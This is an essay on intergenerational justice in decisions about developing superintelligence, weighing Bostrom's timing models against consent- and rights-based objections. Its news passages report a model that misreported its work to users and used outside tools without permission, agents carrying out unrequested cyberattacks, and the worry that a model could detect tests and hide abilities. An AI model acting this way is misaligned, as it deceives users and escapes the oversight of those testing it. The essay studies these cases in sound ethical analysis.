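# Intergenerational justice and decisions about developing advanced AI

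## The decision about advanced AI and the people it affects

Intergenerational justice is the area of moral and political philosophy concerned with what people owe to those who live at other times. In *Justice Between Generations*, Meijers (2018) divides the field between relations among people of different ages in the same society, who argue over pensions and healthcare, and relations with distant descendants, who will inherit the climate and resources the living leave them. Decisions about advanced AI involve both. Several companies are working towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. They hope it will bring cures and great wealth, but warn that they could lose control of it, which at the extreme could end humanity. Most of the people affected have no part in the decision, and a great many of them do not exist yet.

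### A choice of pace and conditions

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he holds that the size of the risk from AI depends on what builders and governments do: how carefully they train a system, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He disagrees with people who see building AI as a single gamble with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, most of the decision is about how fast to go and what has to be true before anyone goes further, rather than whether to build AI at all.

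At one end of the range of options, developers build advanced AI as fast as possible, which brings the benefits sooner. Another argument for speed is that slowing down only lets less scrupulous adversaries catch up. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those who made this argument in September 2026, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

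Sacks was answering a proposal to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for "pacing", which would let training and technical progress continue while giving companies enough time to align their models (get them to do what people actually want) and have outside evaluators confirm the work. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours, but Berkowitz noted that it remained to be seen whether the four meant the same thing by "slow".

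Another plan is to pause near the end, continuing development until systems approach a dangerous level of ability and then stopping until the builders can show that the next step is safe. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, comes close to this. It proposes limits, which would change over time, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and requires proof of sufficient safeguards before each new threshold of capability. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, read the statement as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That reading is harsh, but it points to a real difficulty with conditional pauses. Their effect depends on who judges the safeguards and how strictly, and could range from full-speed development if every system passes to a ban if none could.

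Berkowitz describes a push by Senator Bernie Sanders to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

Companies are already making such choices. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that observers expected a major improvement, above all on tasks the model would carry out without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission,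 and at times turned to outside tools even where this might be unsafe.

When OpenAI dropped the release, people who would have used the model for their work had to do without it, while bystanders whom a deceptive agent might have harmed avoided a risk that most of them had never heard of. OpenAI's staff weighed these effects against each other by the company's own standard. The decision was relatively modest, since OpenAI dropped one release and turned to the safety of later models, which, Zeff reports, it expected to be even more capable.

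Release is also a late point at which to decide, because a system can do damage while its makers are still training or testing it. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Anthropic has since delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It has also begun to wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter piece *AI* that Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for that wait. These delays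 are much shorter than the decades that philosophers tend to discuss, but they raise the same question of who benefits from the wait and who is made worse off by it.

### Four outcomes

Sorting the possible results into four groups helps with questions of justice. This sorting leaves aside their likelihood, about which informed people disagree widely.

Extinction means that everyone alive dies and nobody comes after them. In a locked-in bad future, humanity survives under institutions, values or a distribution of power that later people cannot realistically change, such as a worldwide dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow. Both count as an existential catastrophe, the usual term for human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A good future could arrive soon enough for most people now living to enjoy it, or much the same future could arrive so late that many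 of them miss it.

These categories are crude, and real outcomes could mix them. A ban that is never lifted fits none of them neatly. Under such a ban, people would live much as they do now, and whether that counts as a loss depends on how much better one thinks superintelligence could have made their lives.

### Four groups of people

Meijers distinguishes two senses of "generation": an age group, such as everyone between 20 and 30, and a birth cohort, such as everyone born between 1945 and 1955. People move through age groups but stay in the same cohort for life. Generations overlap when some of their members are alive at the same time. When they do not overlap, the earlier generation can greatly affect the later one, which can do nothing in return. Meijers points out that this poses a difficulty for many familiar theories of justice, because a theory that bases duties on shared institutions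 or on cooperation for mutual advantage is hard to extend to people with whom nobody alive can share or trade anything.

The people alive while AI comes to do most of the work that humans now do are often lumped together as the transition generation. They include infants and people in their nineties, and their interests diverge. An old or seriously ill person may have only a few years left, so only an early good future is of much use to them. Amodei mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. A healthy person of twenty can afford to wait ten or twenty years for the same cure, and has far more life to lose if something goes wrong. (A twenty-year-old with a fatal illness belongs, for this purpose, with the old.)

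People born over the next few decades will live from birth with the results of the transition to advanced AI. Their lives will overlap with those of today's young, who will often be their parents. People in the far future will not overlap with anyone alive today. If they exist at all, they will almost certainly outnumber everyone else many times over.

| Outcome | The old and ill | The young | People soon to be born | People of the far future |
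|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Lose the few years they had left | Lose most of a life | Never exist, or die in childhood | Never exist |
| Locked-in bad future | Spend their last years in it | Spend most of their lives in it | Spend their whole lives in it | Spend their whole lives in it, with no way out |
| Good future, soon | Gain most from speed, since cures may reach them in time | Gain for most of their lives | Gain from birth | Gain |
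| Good future, later | Mostly die before it comes | Gain after a wait, though some miss it | Gain for part or all of their lives | Gain almost exactly as much as if it had come soon |

The sharpest conflict in the table is between the old and ill, for whom a delay may be fatal, and almost everyone else. Philosophers who study justice between age groups already disagree about how to weigh it. On what Meijers calls the lifetime view, which Thomas Nagel and John Rawls defended, justice compares whole lives. Someone who dies at eighty-five, a year before the cure, has had a much larger share than someone killed by a catastrophe at twenty. Dennis McKerlie objects that this view overlooks how badly off people can be at a given moment. He holds that the worse off someone is now, the stronger the reason to help them, whatever their lifetime total. A patient dying today therefore has a stronger claim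 on McKerlie's view than on the lifetime view.

The extinction row is odd in another way. In its last column there is nobody to suffer the loss.

### Whose good counts, and how

Two families of views disagree about whether extinction is worse because it would prevent future people from existing. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and the narrowest version counts only people who already exist. On an impersonal view, good lives count in an outcome's favour even if the people living them might never have existed. Someone with an impersonal view therefore sees a vast loss in the absence of future people, while someone with a person-affecting view sees no loss there. Both agree that extinction is terrible for the people it kills.

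A separate question is whether the amount of good settles what one ought to do. Utilitarians think it does, because they hold that the right choice is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Non-consequentialist theories hold that rights, consent, fairness or what one can justify to each person also matter. Either position can be combined with different views about future people. Some utilitarians count only the well-being of existing people, and some philosophers who believe in rights also think it would be a great pity if there were no one after us. Meijers notes that some defenders of a narrow person-affecting principle found that it left them without duties to remote generations, and so appeal to impersonal obligations to restore those duties.

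The best-known argument about speed and safety is impersonal and utilitarian. It compares choices by expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) concludes that a standard utilitarian should always choose safety over speed where the two conflict, even though delay would forgo an enormous number of lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly ten trillion stars. If an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around each, it could hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay in settling it would forgo more than ten trillion lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Such a delay would lose a tiny fraction of the total, while an existential catastrophe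 would lose nearly all of it. Bostrom estimates that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, which is one per cent of a billion years.

Many people can follow the arithmetic and still reject the argument. Some do not accept the premise that a life that never begins is a loss comparable to a life cut short. A couple who decide against having a child wrong nobody, however happy the child would have been, and it is hard to see how the same omission becomes an enormous wrong when multiplied by trillions. Bostrom would reply that the claim is about how much value the world contains and does not depend on anyone being wronged. That reply states the impersonal view fairly, but it gives people who do not already hold the view little reason to adopt it.

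Other critics grant that a long and happy future would be a great good, but object to what Bostrom's calculation would permit. Suppose that a government could lower existential risk by one percentage point by withholding every medical benefit of AI for two hundred years. Everyone alive today would die without those benefits. On Bostrom's figures, the reduction in risk would justify a delay of ten million years, so two hundred years would be a negligible loss. Non-consequentialists ask how the policy could be justified to the people who died waiting. Many think it is not enough to tell them that they were outnumbered by people who may never exist, even if a shorter delay would have been reasonable to ask of them.

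The living still have duties to people who do not yet exist. Meijers gives the example of Ben, who gives defective toys to a friend planning to conceive soon. The toys will one day injure the child, and the fact that the child did not exist when Ben gave them away does not excuse him. We can see that Ben has acted wrongly without Bostrom's sum over galaxies. By the same reasoning, people who build a dangerous system today are responsible to the children it injures in twenty years' time. The case is harder to make over longer periods because of the non-identity problem: a policy that changes who is born seems to leave no one worse off than they would otherwise have been. Even so, most people who reject Bostrom's sum still think it would be wrong to leave a ruined world to whoever comes next.

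Some of them accept the procreative asymmetry. In the form Meijers describes, it is bad for someone to come into existence with a life not worth living, but not good for someone to come into existence with a happy one. If lives in a locked-in bad future would be miserable enough, a believer in the asymmetry has strong reason to prevent them for the sake of the people who would live them, but has no such reason to prevent extinction and must object to it on behalf of the living.

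Bostrom argues that the case for safety changes if possible people are not counted. For a utilitarian with a person-affecting view, extinction would deprive each living person of perhaps 40 years of life on average. That would be a disaster of roughly the same order as world poverty, hunger and disease, so it does not override every other concern. But some people now alive might survive long enough to benefit from very advanced technology, including through far longer lives, and Bostrom thinks it overconfident to put the chance below about 1%. They would gain only if the technology arrived before they died. A person-affecting utilitarian should therefore care a good deal about speed, and balance the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe. Bostrom says views that include non-utilitarian elements might or might not favour either conclusion, depending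 on the elements.

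## The case for speed on behalf of people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the person-affecting view he touched on in 2003 and works out when superintelligence should arrive if only existing people count. He makes a detailed case for speed, though he is best known for arguing against it for the sake of people who might live later.

Bostrom is answering people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. He replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and restore old bodies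 to youthful health.

Bostrom compares developing advanced AI to operating on a patient with advanced heart disease, while opponents often compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death for no good reason. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of a fatal attack that adds up. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but success brings many more years in better health. A sensible patient would ask whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available soon, and what they would lose by waiting.

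### The risk worth taking for a longer life

Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level that healthy people in their early twenties enjoy in rich countries, around 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for about another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

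(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The more general formula allows for differences in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀)

Here m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. When the yearly risk is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years give an m₀ of 1/40 and an m₁ of 1/1,400. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. The limit is again 97% if the two are equal, and it rises to 98.6% if life after the launch is twice as good.

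The limit falls quickly as the benefit shrinks. If medicine makes little progress against ageing and life expectancy rises only from 40 to 60 years, then m₁ is 1/60 and the limit drops to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. That is still a huge risk to take with everyone's life, but most of the difference between 33% and 97% comes from one assumption about what medicine will achieve.

If that assumption holds, age makes little difference to whether launching beats never launching. By the same formula, someone with five years left gains from a launch at any risk below 99.6%, and someone with sixty years left gains at any risk below 95.7%. They differ more on how long to wait before launching.

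An earlier model gave similar results. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors who valued their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks.

### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between launching today and never launching. A patient who would accept a terrible operation rather than none would still put it off if surgeons were improving quickly. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying at the ordinary rate. The best time to launch is then the moment when the risk has fallen to

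(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r measures the speed of safety progress. (If a year of research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk, r is −ln(1 − g).) Above that level, another year of research lowers the danger by enough to make up for the people who die while waiting. Below it, it does not.

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19%, and it takes 9.4 years to get there from a starting risk of 50%. If research halves the risk every year, the threshold is about 3%, and the wait is only 3.9 years. If research removes just 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that it is best to launch at once, even at 50%. Both very fast and very slow progress therefore favour an early launch. (One entry in Bostrom's table of results looks like a slip. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year it has a wait of 14.3 years, where his formula gives about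 31.)

He then adds assumptions about how people value their future years. The table shows the best wait in three cases, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Risk of 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk of 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk of 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
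| Life is twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait |
| Each extra year adds less than the one before | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting lowers the headline figure the most. At 3% a year, the acceptable risk in the first model falls from 97% to about 44%, because 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 undiscounted years, while the 40 years that people already expect are worth about 18. Bostrom says that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high. But in his results for 3%, the best wait is between 29 and 825 years whenever the starting risk is 50% or more and research removes between 0.1% and 1% of it a year. His finding that delays should be modest depends a good deal on safety research going reasonably well, or on life after the launch being much better.

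The last row reflects a common attitude to risk. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, which suggests that they value the years they already expect more than the ones they might add. Bostrom takes the strength of this preference from studies in health economics. Accounting for it lengthens the best wait somewhat, but in the middle case people would still do best to launch with a 21% chance that everyone dies.

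So far the models assume that safety research always goes at the same speed. Bostrom thinks it more likely that it would speed up once developers had a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because researchers could then test that system and use it to help with their work. He assumes that they would cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after that point, then at 25% for another year, then at 5% or 10% for five years, and at 2% after that. On these figures a pause of 1.3 years removes almost half the remaining risk, and in many of his scenarios it is best to end the pause there. Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that if people could also choose how soon to reach that point, it would often be best to get there early and leave time for the pause.

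Many of his best pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes research slows down. We can use the models to decide what to do if there is a burst of safety progress at the end, but they are not evidence that one will come.

Safety tests allow developers to launch if the results are good and wait if they are not, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so they catch very dangerous systems but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even these weak tests help a little. In one scenario they lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another they shorten the pause by two years but slightly increase the risk. Bostrom notes that the gains disappear if the people in charge will not let the results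 change their decision.

The case for speed also depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else will save the living from old age. If we became confident that other medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, a fifty-year wait would lead to no more ordinary deaths among the living than a wait of under ten years does now. Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, where readers brought up preserving brains for later revival. He agreed that progress in preservation or longevity medicine would make it better to wait longer, but he doubted that many people would sign up for preservation.

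### Who is worse off

The averages hide the conflict between the young and those who are old or ill, who may die before a later launch. People whose lives are miserable also have reason to hurry, since they have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable. Prioritarians hold that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. If they give extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, they should favour an earlier launch than someone who counts everyone's gains equally.

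Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries. Poor countries' younger populations narrow this gap but do not close it, so in his view they do not give people there more reason to wait.

The strength of the case for speed depends on which age group counts as worse off. The case is stronger if people are worse off for having few years left, as the old do, and weaker if they are worse off for having lived few years so far, as the young have. Bostrom rejects the second view. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill them both at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. It seems wrong to him that the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim just for having lived less so far. He finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. By that measure, people of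 around 80 do worst in rich countries, since the young can look forward to decades of medical progress, so this view also favours speed. He leaves the answer open for poor countries, where many infants die.

What he calls the "full cup" view reverses the argument. On this view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age adds little, as if a life were a cup that could hold only so much. Most of the value of a 1,400-year lifespan then disappears, although better health and greater wealth would still count. The old have little to lose or gain because they have already had their full share, while an early launch could kill the young before they get theirs. A prioritarian who accepts this view should therefore put the interests of the young first and wait much longer.

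Bostrom thinks the view is appealing because old age now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of friends and abilities. Without these, it is hard to see why a year should stop being worth living because seventy others came before it. He adds that old people often disagree with the view even under present conditions. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year in exchange for excellent health.

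This is a good reply to the claim that extra years have no value to the old. It is a weaker reply to the related "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which Bostrom mentions in a footnote. Like the lifetime view, the fair innings view compares whole lives. It gives priority to people who will otherwise miss out on a fair share, meaning a normal lifespan. One can agree that another century would be wonderful for a woman of eighty-five and still think it unfair to give her a chance of it by risking the first sixty years of someone else's adult life. Bostrom points out that the fair share would grow if living to 500 became normal. But during the transition, the risk would fall on young people who have not had even today's normal lifespan.

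### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. Nobody can choose exactly when superintelligence arrives, and trying to delay it might turn out worse than either getting the intended delay or not trying. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong.

During a pause, developers might carry on in secret or move to less scrupulous countries. An exemption for national security could push AI development into military hands, with less openness and a greater risk of a coup. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI abilities could jump suddenly when it ended, which would be more dangerous than steady progress.

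Other risks of a pause are political. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people would be less willing to accept one when it mattered. Officials might write rules that add paperwork without making anything safer. States might accuse each other of cheating on an agreement, and the machinery needed to enforce it could help a future dictatorship. A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom imagines a series of decision-makers, each young and healthy enough to have good reason to wait a few more decades. When those decades had passed, their successors would have the same reason to wait.

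How far these dangers apply depends on who pauses. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company using up its head start on extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. He estimates the present lead at a few months, so the pause would also be short. A government could enforce a longer one, but with more risk of bureaucracy, militarisation and the pause lasting too long. A worldwide ban would leave fewer places to evade it, which would also make it the most likely to become permanent. He grants that even a failed campaign for a pause could do some good, for instance by bringing more money into safety research.

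The list is useful but one-sided. Bostrom describes in less detail how a race to superintelligence could go wrong, and many of the same failures, such as secrecy, militarisation and the seizure of power, could also happen in a race. He does not say how likely any of these failures are.

### What the critics say

The mathematician Olle Häggström, a longtime admirer of Bostrom's work, was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom's paper measures almost everything by how long and how pleasantly people live, and very little by what they want. He suspects that most people, if asked, would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and would think the question mad. That is only a guess, but showing that a gamble would give people more expected years clearly doesn't show that they would want to take it.

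Bostrom considers that people care about one another, but he expects the effects roughly to cancel out, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. Häggström replies that he cares about generations who do not exist yet, and that no opposing preference cancels this one. Because the preference belongs to a living person, even someone who counts only the living has reason to include it. It is uncertain how common this preference is. One commenter on LessWrong cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way.

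In Bostrom's own model, even a little concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. People alive now would then do best to wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of those who come later, they could wait nearly twenty years and launch at a risk of about 6%. The sacrifice would not be evenly spread, since on the model's figures about 18% of the people now alive would die during the extra wait. Even so, many people might think it worth making to cut the risk of extinction by two-thirds.

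Häggström is also shocked that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, similarly objected on LessWrong that in Bostrom's surgery comparison, a planner seems to decide when to operate, without regard to the patient's wishes. Bostrom answered that a patient would presumably make the final decision, and that one can study the risks of an operation without settling who should decide on it. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it weakens the comparison, since one patient's consent does not permit a surgeon to operate on other people.

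Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. They too were all going to die, and he thinks they would have bet everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct long ago. Suppose an alchemist in 1300 had a potion with a 5% chance of making everyone alive nearly immortal and a 95% chance of killing them all. On Bostrom's first model, using it would have raised life expectancy, but none of us would be here. A principle of justice between generations should not rely on luck to stop each generation from causing human extinction, and it was only luck that no real alchemist had anything like a 5% chance.

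Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be one of the views represented in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which different ethical views share influence over a decision. He also thought it fit how governments behave better than the impersonal view does, since they spend far more on people alive now than on the distant future. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. If the person-affecting view is only one of several views to be weighed, the alchemist example gives us no reason to ignore it, though it is a strong reason not to rely on it alone.

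Another reader focused on footnote 21, where Bostrom explains that his probability of doom assumes an all-or-nothing outcome, but could more generally be the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore exactly as good as the certain death of 97% of people, chosen at random, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, but the first looks even worse to anyone who cares at all about humanity's future, because the survivors of the second could have descendants.

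Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that the later models take more into account. He added that killing a random part of the population may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the results are the same by every measure, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances. These points are reasonable, but they are non-consequentialist, and his models include no such considerations. If we use them to rule out the lottery, we also have to ask whether launching a system that will probably kill everyone counts as allowing progress to continue, since it looks much more like something that particular people do to everyone else.

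Another objection is that the models include no outcome worse than death. Some LessWrong commenters feared that a few people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse. If every failed launch led to a life as long as the one a successful launch would bring, and as bad as that life would be good, the limit in the first model would fall from 97% to about 49%.

### A claim of justice or a hope

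Even if Bostrom is right about how much the old and the ill stand to gain, that alone does not show that anyone would wrong them by waiting. People have a claim of justice to something only if someone else owes it to them, however great their interest in it.

If a cure for ageing existed and a government withheld it for no good reason, the people who died without it would have a very strong complaint. The fact that ageing is natural would hardly weaken that complaint, since smallpox is natural too. Superintelligence is different because the cure does not exist, and trying to get it could kill people who never asked for it. A man dying of kidney failure has a claim to a fair place in the queue for a transplant, but he has no claim to an experiment that might save him and might also kill everyone in the hospital, even if his expected gain is enormous.

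A defender of speed could argue that companies are already trying to build superintelligence, so a government that stops them is preventing a rescue, which is worse than failing to carry one out. This objection has some force, because anyone who imposes a delay owes the dying a good reason. But we may stop a rescuer who is about to drive through a crowd, and the danger to the crowd is a good enough reason to give the person waiting for help. The danger that superintelligence poses to other people could justify a delay in the same way.

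The strength of the claim also varies among the people Bostrom groups together. On the fair innings view, a child with leukaemia has a stronger claim to rescue than a healthy man of ninety, although both would gain from an early launch. Many of the poorest people who die young die of conditions that doctors already know how to prevent or treat. They have a claim of justice now, which richer people could meet without risking human extinction.

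For most people alive now, rescue from ageing by superintelligence is still only a hope. That hope is reasonable, and it gives them a claim against delaying development carelessly or for longer than safety requires. The claim would grow stronger as the danger fell and the cure became more certain. If researchers ever had a safe system and a treatment that worked, withholding the treatment from old people would be unjust.

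## The case against imposing the risk without consent

Suppose a company launches superintelligence, nobody dies, and everyone gets the long and healthy life Bostrom hopes for. Many people would still say the company had wronged them by risking their lives without asking. On this view, exposing people to a grave and irreversible risk without their agreement is wrong in itself, even if the result is good.

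*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) introduces the view with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing all four of you. You would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He thinks three differences each oblige Altman to be more careful than the driver: nobody can reliably estimate the AI risk, far more is at stake, and the driver at least asks the passengers.

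The comparison is unfair to Altman in one respect, since curing diseases matters far more than saving five minutes. But we can add a passenger who is having a heart attack and will die unless he reaches the hospital across the canal. The jump may now be a sensible gamble for him, as surgery is for Bostrom's heart patient, but it still isn't up to him or the driver to make that gamble for the other passengers. We can object on their behalf without showing that the jump is a bad bet.

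People have risked everyone's life before. Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, some physicists feared that it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and thought this very unlikely, but they ended their report (dated 1946, after the test) by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström finds the same tone in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that more research was needed, and released the model.

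People who object to imposing a risk without consent have to judge the decision by what the decision-makers knew at the time. When physicists went ahead with the Trinity test in 1945, they did not know whether it could set the atmosphere on fire. We now know that it could not have, so in one sense of the word, the test put nobody at risk of a burning atmosphere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk illustrates this sense with a woman who does not know whether a grass snake is poisonous. She is uncertain, but there is no risk that the snake will poison her, because grass snakes have no poison. Superintelligence may turn out to be just as harmless, but the decision to build it would still have to be judged by what its developers knew when they made it.

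### How much risk, and how often

Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to need permission. He would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, and he notes that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe. A one-in-a-million risk is less clear-cut. If eight billion people each face it, the expected death toll is 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He is reluctant to rest his case on such calculations, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to well-known paradoxes. He also leaves future generations out of his argument. Counting Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ possible future people would raise the expected toll to ten billion, but Häggström thinks the threat to people alive now is reason enough to act.

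In *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström treats this as the extinction risk at which Aaronson would want to halt AI development, which is slightly different. Häggström does not give his own parameter, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. In 2023 Amodei put that risk at 10 to 25%.

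A limit of 2% sounds cautious until one applies it to each new model. If every release has an independent probability *p* of ending humanity, the chance of surviving *n* releases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a risk of 2% and 35 releases, that is

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49,

so humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. To keep the total risk from 35 releases at 2%, developers would have to hold each one to about 0.06%. The real risks are probably not independent, since a model that does no harm gives us some reason to trust a similar one. The danger may also be concentrated in the few releases that bring a large jump in ability. But a developer who asks only whether the next release is tolerable will miss how the risks add up. The same goes for generations. If each one allowed itself a single 2% gamble with extinction, humanity would have less than an even chance of lasting 35 generations, or about nine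 centuries.

Aaronson can decide his own "Faust parameter", the risk he would accept for the sake of knowledge. Other people would accept more or less, and some would accept none. A person or company that launches a dangerous system imposes its own choice of risk on everybody else.

Consent also has to be informed, and at present nobody could tell people what they would be agreeing to. Companies test models for dangerous abilities, but Häggström argues that testers cannot try every situation a model will encounter, and that a clever enough model could recognise a test and hide what it can do. Testing is risky too, because a model that is dangerously good at manipulating people could manipulate the testers. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson notes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that experts have made mistakes before. For a member of the public, the possibility that they are wrong again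 may be the largest part of the risk.

### Whether people have a right against risk

Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger. The chamber is empty, and the stranger wakes up unaware of it. Almost everyone would say that the player did something terrible, but it is hard to say what the stranger lost. Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that we have a claim against other people that they not impose risks of harm on us. If she was right, the player was reckless and deserves blame, but may not have infringed any of the stranger's rights.

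David McCarthy defended a right not to be put at risk. He argued that people may often infringe it for good reasons, but that they then owe something to those they endanger. John Oberdiek traces the wrong to a loss of autonomy. Someone who sets traps in a wood takes safe paths away from walkers, even if nobody steps in a trap. By the same reasoning, a company that might kill everyone takes away everyone's option of living without that danger. I find this the most helpful explanation of why imposing a risk can be wrong even if no harm results, though it applies equally to much smaller risks.

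The usual objection to a right against being put at risk is that, without limits, it would drastically restrict what anyone could do. Klaus Steigleder makes this point in *Risk and Rights*, but adds that people who believe in rights cannot treat putting others at risk as generally harmless either. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Sune Holm examines two replies: that a risk violates the right only above some threshold, and that people may infringe the right as long as they pay compensation. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the objection seems to defeat the right unless someone can explain where the threshold lies.

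Hansson suggests a different test, in which everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Road traffic comes close to passing because drivers endanger each other, all need the roads, and are bound by the same speed limits. A factory that poisons a village to supply cheap paint to a distant city fails the test, even if the city gains more than the village loses, because the villagers get nothing in return for their risk.

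If Bostrom's figures are right, launching superintelligence might benefit most people now alive, but that would not settle whether the arrangement is fair. A few companies choose the risk and could make enormous profits from it, while a farmer in Malawi bears the same danger of extinction and has no influence over them. She cannot endanger them in return, as drivers can endanger each other. A rights theorist could therefore accept all of Bostrom's calculations and still conclude that nobody is entitled to act on them yet.

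### What is missing between generations

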